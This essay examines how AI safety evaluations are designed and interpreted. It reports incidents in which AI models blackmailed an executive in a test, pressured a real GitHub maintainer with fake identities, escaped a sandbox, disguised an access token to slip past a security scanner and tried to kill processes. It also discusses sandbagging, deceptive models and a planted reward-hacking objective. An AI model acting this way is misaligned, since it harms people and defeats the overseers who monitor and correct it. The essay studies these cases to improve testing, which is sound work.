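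The results also depended on whether the model thought it was being tested. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. These statements may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But the gap makes the scenario a poor basis for a cut-off. If a regulator banned models with a blackmail rate above 10%, a model that always suspected a test might pass, while a model with the same tendencies that believed the scenario was real would fail.

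*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't want. It compares the field to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first thought Nim was forming sentences, but later found from video recordings that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

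Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in studies of scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what counts as scheming, and describe models in terms that imply human motives. If the instructions strongly suggest a goal and the setting offers one dramatic way to achieve it, the model may be following those cues, much as Nim followed his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues want the field to continue, with explicit hypotheses and better comparisons.

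The blackmail study is less vulnerable to some of these criticisms than to others. It reports rates over many runs instead of a few selected transcripts. It also has a control in which the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, and the models didn't blackmail anyone. This makes it unlikely that the models blackmailed the executive merely because the emails mentioned an affair. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model was protecting itself or playing the part that the story seemed to require.

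Researchers who build such scenarios can reply that for some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. An executive who receives a threat is no better off if the model was playing a role. The study's stated aim was to find dangerous behaviour before companies give models more autonomy and access to sensitive information, and a search for possible failures has to include unusual situations. One clear failure shows that safety training doesn't reliably prevent this behaviour, which is useful for a company to know when deciding whether to let an agent read everyone's email unsupervised.

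This is a good defence of the experiments as exploration, but it doesn't justify treating their rates as forecasts. Later evidence has made the concern more credible. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used them to pressure a real person, who maintained a software project on GitHub, into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Because the model pressured someone outside the test, the fictional setting can't explain everything, but a single incident isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen.

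## When threshold tests are expected to explain behaviour

People also make the opposite mistake of expecting a pass-or-fail test to explain a model's behaviour. Suppose a model passes a test for sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to its assigned work. The developer knows that the model did no damage in the test, but has to know why it passed before concluding that it is trustworthy.

### The argument from compressed scores

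The case against reading an explanation into a score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A pass or fail compresses many observations into one result.
2. Different causes can produce the same result.
3. What a model does in a new setting depends on the cause.
4. The result alone therefore can't tell anyone what the model will do in a new setting.

A sabotage test might consist of 200 office tasks, with a rule that the model fails if it damages any of them. The transcripts could run to thousands of pages, but a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the developer was already 95% sure of a pass, the result carries only about 0.3 bits on average. Distinguishing three equally likely causes of the model's behaviour takes about 1.6 bits, which is more than a single pass or fail can provide.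 More tests help only if the causes would lead to different results.

The third premise has an exception. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, we can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set. This prediction doesn't require knowing how the model finds the answers. The cause matters when conditions change, for example when the model gets longer tasks, better tools or less supervision, or when a more capable version replaces it.

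### Three models that pass a sabotage test

Three models could pass the same sabotage test for different reasons. The first is willing to damage the work but can't work out how. The second could easily do it but is unwilling. The third is able and willing, but it recognises the test and behaves well until the test is over.

Testers can check whether a model is unable to sabotage by helping it do so. They can point out an opportunity, supply tools, or train the model on examples of sabotage, then see whether it succeeds. A model that still fails after a serious effort probably lacks the ability. But a model that recognises tests may deliberately underperform in this one too, and so look unable. Barnett and Thiergart think training might overcome this sandbagging when people can supply examples of the skill. Training can't overcome it for a kind of attack that no human has thought of, because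 there are no examples to train on.

It is harder to tell an unwilling model from one that recognises the test. Testers can make tests more realistic, watch the model in real work, or interfere with the parts of its internal state that seem to represent being tested. They can also build a honeypot, a situation in which the model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. A model that does no harm there may be unwilling or may have recognised the trap, so Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can reveal misalignment but can't provide robust evidence of alignment.

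A pass is still informative because it rules out a model that is able, willing and unaware of the test. The table gives each kind of model an invented starting probability and shows how a pass changes it.

| Kind of model | Probability before the test | Probability after a pass | Sabotages ordinary work now | A more capable version would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing but unable | 40% | 50% | No | Yes |
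| Able but unwilling | 30% | 37.5% | No | No |
| Able and willing, but recognises tests | 10% | 12.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Able and willing, and doesn't recognise tests | 20% | 0% | Yes | Yes |

The pass lowers the probability that the model will sabotage ordinary work from 30% to 12.5%. For a more capable version with the same tendencies, the probability falls only from 70% to 62.5%. The pass is therefore much more informative for a developer deciding whether to keep using today's model than for one planning its successor.

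### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on separate claims about what the models can do and what they tend to do, not on a single score. The relevant part mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". Anthropic argues that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that lacking them would limit the harm the models could do unnoticed. Anthropic also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

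Anthropic has four lines of evidence against pervasive hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone, and "very unlikely" overall. Combining the evidence this way works if the lines are independent. For example, if each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of four, together they would cut them by a factor of 256. But if all four had the same weakness, together they might be little stronger than one alone. Anthropic acknowledges a possible shared weakness, that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

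The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for this risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and involved no new tests, so they assessed Anthropic's argument without measuring the risk separately.

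METR was therefore more convinced that the models were unable to cause a catastrophe than that they were unwilling. The distinction hardly matters for assessing the July models, but it determines how long the assessment holds. In the 2025 sabotage report that METR also reviewed, Anthropic argued that its reassuring assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would apply to future models within a specified scope. The right scope depends on the reason for the assessment. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the assessment holds only until the next large gain in ability, but if the risk is low because of how Anthropic trained them, the assessment holds only until the training changes.

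Limits on ability are also getting harder to demonstrate. In June, METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the abilities of Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. Evidence of limited ability was the part of Anthropic's case that METR found most convincing, and it may be the first part to fail.

### An OpenAI model that behaved differently in use

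OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. This model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff monitored access, and the model then behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not shown.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was in a sandbox that blocked outside access. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, then submitted its result to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had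 already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

Earlier models had faced the same obstacle and given up. They would have passed a test of whether models stay in the sandbox, but they stayed inside because they were less persistent and didn't find a flaw. Their behaviour was no reason to expect that a model trained to keep trying would also stay inside.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had solved its assigned problem in private submissions, and it tried to get their solutions. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

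A test that counted how often models evade a control would have scored both cases the same, but they may have different causes. In the GitHub case, the model had two conflicting instructions and may have lost track of OpenAI's. Forgetting doesn't explain the other case well, because the model identified the control and planned a way around it. Only someone reading the transcripts would notice this difference.

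OpenAI paused access and investigated. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. But OpenAI gave no figures. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better memory, because OpenAI also built new tests from the failures, gave users more control, and introduced a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause a session.

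To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The reruns show how well the monitor catches known kinds of failure, but they provide little evidence about why the model misbehaves.

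OpenAI's experience also supports the exception to the argument, which is that developers can make useful predictions without a full explanation if the tests resemble the work closely enough. The company found that when the model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. However, OpenAI could build these tests only after seeing the failures.

### Why the GPT-6.1 Astra verdict left the cause open

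On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its original task without asking for further directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help.

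These results justified the decision whatever their cause, because a model that exceeds its task and misreports what it did can do more harm the more a company expects it to work unsupervised. But Jain's explanation described the model's behaviour without identifying its cause, and the right fix depends on the cause.

- If training had rewarded the model for claiming success, OpenAI would need to change how it graded the model's work.
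- If the model had lost track of its instructions, the memory training that helped the earlier model might help again.
- If the model had understood its limits and ignored them, better memory would not help and might even make it more effective at getting around them.

A developer that doesn't know the cause of a failure can still retrain the model until it passes. But the training may only teach the model to hide the problem, as with OpenAI's o3. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. If real improvement and concealment are equally likely before the test, and either would produce a pass, then a pass leaves them equally likely.

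Tests in new situations provide more information. Suppose a model that has really improved passes an unfamiliar test 95% of the time, while one that has only learned the old tests passes 50% of the time. A single pass raises the probability of real improvement from 50% to 66%, and passes on three independent tests raise it to 87%. The low cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is useful evidence of this kind, but it can't show whether OpenAI found the cause of the earlier model's deception or whether the two models had the same problem.

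### Testing what developers understand

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed evaluating how well developers understand their models, not only how the models behave. A developer would have to show that it knew what kind of model its training had produced, and why. Hubinger was especially concerned about deceptive models, which behave well in tests because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model could pass a purely behavioural test, but a developer that understood how the model worked might recognise the deception.

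Understanding is hard to measure. A regulator can't just ask developers whether they understand their models, and a standard based on one research technique might soon be out of date. A regulator could instead have developers predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, then check the predictions. The test would need to focus on situations where the model's behaviour changes, because a developer who always predicts good behaviour will usually be right about a well-behaved model without understanding it.

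In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried a different approach, called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that these systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

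This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers had planted an objective distinct enough to recognise. A tendency that emerges by accident may be harder to describe. The result also matters for outside evaluation, because many outside testers have only the kind of access that the unsuccessful team had.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in its internal state associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so recognising the tests had probably contributed to its good results. The method isn't conclusive, because changing a model's internal state may also impair its judgement.

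Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think behavioural evaluations have limits that more effort can't remove. One is that testers can't be sure their elicitation was good enough. At first, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. After other researchers gave it better tools and a better workflow, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

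Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess the risk of misuse, provided they are better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. Testers may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the model or the developer releases it openly. A misaligned model acting on its own is harder to assess because it might use abilities that no human has brought out. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs will always come first, since a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the simpler abilities that testers are watching for.

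The claim that evaluations can't establish upper bounds is right if a bound has to be certain. But a developer deciding about safeguards only needs the probability of danger to be low enough, and repeated failure by skilled testers is some evidence of that. The jump from 5% to 100% shows that the original testers hadn't tried hard enough, but it doesn't show that harder testing would have been uninformative. The point about misaligned models is stronger, because testers can't estimate how much ability they have missed if the model is hiding it.

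Barnett and Thiergart attribute these limits to measuring models by their observed behaviour, so their argument is also a reason to pursue Hubinger's proposal. Anthropic's 2026 risk report goes some way towards this by including evidence about how the company trained its models, but METR still found the case inadequate. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Someone can reasonably hold both views if the evidence about current models doesn't explain their behaviour well enough to predict how future models will behave.

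### Stopping without an explanation

A developer can follow a rule for stopping without knowing what caused the behaviour that triggered it. People should leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds, even if nobody knows where the fire is. OpenAI was able to pause its long-running model as soon as it saw the failures and study them afterwards. If it had needed to identify the cause first, the model would have stayed in use during the investigation. Barnett and Thiergart, despite their doubts, think evaluations can indicate the latest point at which a developer must act.

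Requiring an explanation first would also give companies a way to avoid stopping, because they usually supply the explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Misconfiguration and misaligned goals could each be part of the explanation, since a badly configured test can give a model the opportunity to attack someone without making it do so. A rule that required a pause after any unauthorised attack would apply whatever the cause.

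The smoke alarm analogy is less helpful for interpreting a pass. An alarm's silence is reassuring only if the alarm works and is close enough to detect a fire. A developer can stop after a bad result without knowing the cause, but to rely on a good result, it needs evidence that the test would have caught a dangerous model. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An explanation also matters more when a developer wants to resume. If OpenAI had only retrained its long-running model until the model passed the old tests, the company would have had little reason to expect better behaviour, because those tests had missed the failures. Finding the memory problem gave OpenAI a specific repair to check. In July, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out the questions an outside investigation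 should answer and the access it might need.

Some investigations will take months, and others may never find a cause. A developer can still resume limited use under safeguards that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as the monitor that OpenAI used. But those safeguards have to work against a model whose motives nobody understands. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

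## Whether the two kinds can be kept apart, and how to link them

Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers disagree about how much exploratory research differs from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. Objections to the distinction also apply to AI evaluations, because those that trigger decisions rely on confirmatory methods. Some critics object to keeping the data for the two purposes separate, while others object to treating planned tests as better evidence than unplanned ones. The second objection is much stronger than the first.

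### Theories that fit any result

Szollosi and Donkin (2021) call the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research "misguided" in the subtitle of *Arrested Theory Development*. They blame psychology's failed replications on its many flexible theories. They argue that a good theory explains what it is supposed to explain, agrees with other good theories and is hard to adapt to a different result.

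*ReproducibiliTea material on Szollosi & Donkin (2021)* (Nakamura, 2021) summarises the paper's main example. In a 1998 experiment, people did better on a quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. Before a large replication, researchers added and registered a prediction that the effect would be stronger in men. When no such difference appeared, a defender of the theory proposed that participants' awareness of the experiment's purpose had suppressed the effect. Registration made it clear which prediction had come first, but defenders could still fit the theory to any result.

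A suspicion that a model is hiding dangerous abilities can also be made to fit any result, because a high score can be read as danger and a low score as sandbagging. A developer can also explain away evidence of danger. When its model passes every test of laboratory skill, the developer can decide that the real obstacle for novices was always obtaining materials. Fixing a cut-off gives little protection if the developer can later replace the assumption behind it, so the developer should also state in advance what evidence would change that assumption.

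Separating the data is therefore not enough, but it is still useful. Even an excellent theory of how models deceive people wouldn't correct a score that testers had inflated by trying 20 prompts and keeping the one that happened to score highest.

### Using the same data twice

Devezer and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, argue against the rule that researchers may use data only once when testing hypotheses. They show that reuse is valid if the calculation accounts for it. Suppose testers compare two models that misbehave equally often, then use the same results to test whether the model that looked worse is worse. The usual cut-off of 1.64 standard errors, meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, will give a false alarm 10% of the time, because either model could have looked worse by chance. Raising the cut-off to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5%.

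This correction works because the testers know exactly how they used the data. Someone who has spent three weeks reading transcripts and rewriting prompts usually can't say what they would have tested if the transcripts had been different, but they don't need to know this if they test on new questions. The objection is a good reason not to ban reuse entirely, but separate data is still safer for most AI evaluations.

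Devezer and colleagues also warn that registering a bad plan doesn't make it valid. If the planned analysis assumes that results follow a bell curve and they don't, the false alarm rate can be higher than stated even when researchers follow the plan exactly.

Researchers can sometimes reuse data without correction. Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, accept that a result can't support a hypothesis when the reasoning behind that hypothesis already relies on the result, but a different, independent result from the same data can. If testers notice that an agent lies more often near deadlines and hypothesize that deadlines cause lying, those lies can't confirm the hypothesis. The testers could still check in the same data whether the agent's written reasoning mentions the deadline before it lies.

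### Whether the date of a finding matters

Bayesians, who update the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in, have a more basic objection. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false, and neither probability depends on when anyone thought of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". It also gives an example from the philosopher Colin Howson, in which someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share drawn. The data strongly supports this conclusion, even though the person used the same data to reach it.

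The Bayesian is right, as long as the evidence includes how the testers searched. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave on half of a developer's prompts and a harmless one would misbehave on 5%, with each prompt independent of the others. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. A tester then reports a transcript in which the model misbehaved.

- If the tester tried only that prompt, the probability of danger rises to 53%.
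- If the tester tried 20 prompts and reveals only that at least one led to misbehaviour, the probability rises to just 15%, because a harmless model would produce at least one such transcript 64% of the time.
- If the tester reveals that exactly one of the 20 did, the model is almost certainly harmless, because a dangerous one would have misbehaved about ten times.

The same transcript can therefore be evidence of danger or of safety. Outsiders seldom know how many prompts a developer tried, but knowing that a prediction was made before the results came in partly makes up for this. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagines someone who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses. That person probably has a reliable method, whereas someone who recites the results afterwards has given no evidence of one. The timing matters because it indicates how someone reached the claim, so a reader who can see every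 prompt the developer tried needs it less.

### Whether planned tests deserve more weight

Rubin and Donkin claim only that some exploratory tests are more compelling than some confirmatory ones. Researchers who have publicly committed to a prediction may be reluctant to give it up, and their plan may no longer suit the data if something unexpected happens. In OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the unplanned discovery that the model had recalled a known flaw was more informative than the 100% score on the planned test, because it showed that the score might partly reflect memory.

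In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) argue that research lies on a continuum between pure exploration and strict confirmation, and that one study can do some of each. They consider exploration better for finding what might work, while confirmation is better for weeding out false positives. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, they argue that most published studies of statistical methods are essentially exploratory, even if researchers sometimes present them as confirmatory.

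Labeling an analysis exploratory also doesn't make up for poor work. Feest and Devezer (2025) question the assumption that any data analysis is acceptable if researchers call it exploratory. In an AI evaluation, labeling each result makes more sense than labeling the whole test. A report could list the planned score as one kind of evidence and the recalled flaw as another, and describe how the testers found each.

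### Narrow questions and short-lived models

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate over preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours it, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart cites researchers who found that a model trained on many languages could transfer knowledge between them, even across different scripts, and that this worked best when the languages had similar structures. Socart asks how they could have foreseen which comparisons would be interesting, and argues that if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors will steer students towards questions that are easy to register. Zeny replies that exploratory work wouldn't have to be registered, and that a bias towards confirmatory research would be welcome anyway.

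A safety policy could narrow a company's research in the same way. If only listed tests can delay a release, managers have a reason to assign their best testers to those tests and leave nobody to look for other dangers. But this risk comes from giving confirmatory work all the money and prestige. A company can keep the two kinds of data separate and still reserve, say, a fifth of its testers' time for open-ended work.

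A more practical objection is that developers may replace a model before a careful study of it ends, as happened with the laboratory trial of novices. This objection applies much more to evidence of safety than to evidence of danger. If a study shows that last year's model could help a novice make a weapon, this year's stronger model probably can too, but a reassuring result for the old model doesn't show that the new one is safe. Socart also points out that language experiments run much faster than clinical trials. Most of the delay comes from designing a good test, which a developer can do while the next model is still in training.

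### Explore, freeze the test, then confirm

The simplest way to link the two uses is to explore freely, finalize the test, and then run it once on material nobody has used. Drug developers have long worked in similar stages. In phase 2, they typically try a treatment on a few hundred patients and often measure laboratory values instead of health. Phase 3 trials are larger and longer, and generally measure how patients feel, function or survive.

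In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results*. All 22 treatments looked promising in phase 2. In phase 3, 14 failed on effectiveness, one on safety and seven on both.

| Treatment | Phase 2 or pilot result | Phase 3 result |
|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, to prevent heart attacks | Raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" | Patients were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die than those on placebo |
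| Bitopertin, for schizophrenia | Negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal, fell 25% compared with placebo over eight weeks | Two trials lasting a year or more found no significant improvement |
| V710, a vaccine against staph infection | Antibodies lasted up to a year in dialysis patients | In almost 8,000 surgery patients, it prevented infection no better than placebo |
| Capsaicin patch, for nerve pain from HIV | Most of 12 patients reported significantly less pain | One of two controlled trials found relief and the other didn't |

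The capsaicin pilot had few patients and no control group, so a more careful repeat might have exposed the problem. But torcetrapib really did improve cholesterol, so a second phase 2 trial would probably have succeeded too. The danger appeared only when researchers counted heart attacks and deaths. Fresh test questions protect an AI developer against luck and overfitting, but not against having chosen the wrong thing to measure. A new set of biology questions is like another cholesterol trial, so the confirming stage should also measure something closer to the harm people are worried about.

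The FDA chose these cases as illustrations and warns that they don't measure success rates. All of them are failures, so they can't show how often phase 2 results mislead. BioPharma Dive, an industry news site, noted that the collection came out when critics of the FDA's approval standards were rumoured candidates to run the agency, so the FDA had a reason to defend large trials. But the cases prove that a promising early result can be badly wrong, even about whether a treatment helps or harms.

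### One test from suspicion to decision

Suppose a developer wants to let a coding agent work unattended, but worries that the agent may claim to have run checks it skipped. The table shows four stages of a hypothetical test for this.

| Stage | Work | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Testers read transcripts of 400 varied jobs, then write 60 jobs like the suspicious ones, revising them as they go | 6 false claims in 400 jobs, 5 of them near a deadline, then 12 in the 60 new jobs | 3 weeks |
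| Freeze | A separate team writes 500 new jobs with deadlines, and the company fixes its rule | The agent may work unattended only if it makes 16 or fewer false claims | 2 weeks |
| Confirm | Testers run each of the 500 jobs once | 35 false claims | 1 week |
| Check in real work | Staff give the agent 2,000 real jobs while a separate program reruns every check | 24 false claims, of which human reviewers missed 9 | 4 weeks |

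The company set its limit at 16 because it had decided it could tolerate false claims in at most 5% of jobs with deadlines. An agent with a true rate of 5% would average 25 false claims and have less than a 5% chance of making 16 or fewer. An agent with a rate of 2% would pass about 97% of the time.

The agent fails, so the company can't let it work unattended. The explorers were right about the problem but overestimated its size, because they had revised their jobs until the agent misbehaved. The rate fell from 20% in their jobs to 7% in the new ones. In real work it was 1.2%, probably because fewer of those jobs had deadlines. The last stage also showed that reviewers missed more than a third of the false claims, which no set of test jobs could have revealed. The company therefore has good reason to keep the program that reruns the checks.

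The process takes ten weeks, longer than the six weeks between the releases of Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor. Writing 500 jobs at an hour each would also take six or seven people the full two weeks of the second stage. But the developer can keep the rule for its next model and write new jobs while that model trains. The confirming stage would then add only a week before release, although someone would still have to look for new kinds of failure.

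Drug regulation has an important advantage because companies normally can't sell a new drug until the large trials are over, so patients outside the trials aren't exposed to it during testing. An AI developer may release a model before anyone confirms a suspected danger, or may have released it already. Staged testing of AI models therefore needs a rule for the weeks between suspicion and confirmation.

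### Alert thresholds

One such rule is to have a test that takes little effort to run trigger a deeper study instead of a decision about release. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may adjust the alert threshold instead. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), internal governance councils review and approve the plan.

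Running a short test first, and a full study only if the test raises an alert, saves a lot of work. Suppose a company has 20 model versions to check in a year and a full study of each takes a team 30 days. Studying them all would take 600 days. If every version gets a one-day test and only seven trigger an alert, the total falls to 230 days. The company can set the alert threshold low, because a false alarm leads to an extra month of study but doesn't block a release.

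Several models have crossed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one that did so without reaching the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same, according to an excerpt in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which adds that Google continues to deploy safeguards in this area. If every new model crosses the threshold, each still gets a close look, but the alert no longer helps Google decide which models need one.

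Moving the alert threshold can make it useful again, but it also means changing a cut-off after seeing a result. Outsiders could judge the change if Google published the old threshold, the new one and the study that justified the move. Even then, the change would be harder to check than it would have been in February 2025, when Google DeepMind tied a "specific" alert threshold to a set of evaluations. The current thresholds may also draw on expert assessments and other information.

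*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, METR's template policy for smaller developers, suggests publishing two scores for each test. Below the lower score, the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability. The higher score is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. A result between the two would be a natural trigger for further study. Under the template, the developer also repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and stops frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting that its security matches the model's abilities.

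Exploratory work can also lead a company to create a new trigger. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* described the company's approach to misalignment as "exploratory". The following April, Google added "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower than its critical levels. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness, and a model that reaches it needs an assessment of the remaining risk before outside release or high-risk internal use.

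### Safeguards while the evidence is unclear

People remain exposed to the possible risk while a deeper study runs, unless the developer adds safeguards first. Anthropic did so for biological risks when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did the same that July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High capability in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under METR's template, adding safeguards first is the general rule, and the developer stops work if they aren't ready.

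Researchers can then explore without having to produce a verdict by the release date. In the invented example, the developer would have attached the program that reruns the checks as soon as researchers found the first false claims, and could have removed it after ten weeks if the later tests had gone well.

But the developer has less reason to finish the study once the safeguards are in place. The safeguards may stay for years without anyone knowing whether they are necessary, and the model may keep refusing legitimate biologists. A review date would help, as long as the safeguards remain until the developer has ruled out the need for them.

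Safeguards also change what a developer can learn from ordinary use. If a filter blocks dangerous biology questions, a year without an attack is poor evidence that the model couldn't have helped with one. The developer has to keep testing the model without the filter, or they will mistake the filter's success for the model's lack of ability.

### Written arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like a risk report, it can combine planned and unplanned findings. METR's template requires one before a developer trains a more capable model. The case draws on test results, transcripts and forecasts from smaller models, and an outside organisation has to approve it. Google requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level.

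This format suits evidence that doesn't reduce to a score. For example, a single transcript of an agent evading its monitor can refute the claim that the monitor always works. The format's weakness is the flexibility that Szollosi and Donkin criticise. Someone who wants to release a model can wait to see the results before deciding which evidence to emphasise, and a long argument gives them many chances to do this.

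The reasons for accepting a risk can be flexible too. Under Google's framework, the company may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but it means a model can become acceptable because a competitor released a similar one with too few safeguards.

Developers can make a written argument less flexible by stating in advance what would defeat it. For example, a developer that relies on monitoring could commit to withdrawing its safety case if the model evades the monitor in more than 2 of 100 new attempts. The argument could still use every exploratory finding, but at least one planned test could overturn it.

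### Who holds the questions

All these designs work better if the people who explore don't control the material used to confirm their findings. Søgaard and colleagues imagine the Greek physician Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could form a hypothesis from one soldier, register it and test it on the other nine. He could also look at all ten first, register what he already knows and then test it on the same soldiers, and nobody reading the registration could tell which he had done.

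An AI company can have a separate team or an outside organisation write and keep the final questions so that the explorers can't see them, just as Hippocrates couldn't look at the nine soldiers if someone else had charge of them. The explorers tell the question writers what behaviour they suspect, and the question writers tell them nothing about the test until it is over. In METR's template, a committee and an outside organisation make the final decision about which abilities a model lacks.

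The question writers still depend on the explorers' description of the problem, which may name the wrong cause. If the coding agent made false claims because its jobs were long, and the jobs with deadlines happened to be longer, 500 short jobs with deadlines would miss the problem. Outsiders should therefore be free to explore the model too, since they may notice mistakes that the company's own staff no longer see. But outsiders who explore for weeks also develop favourite theories, so different people should write the final questions, even if they work for the same organisation.
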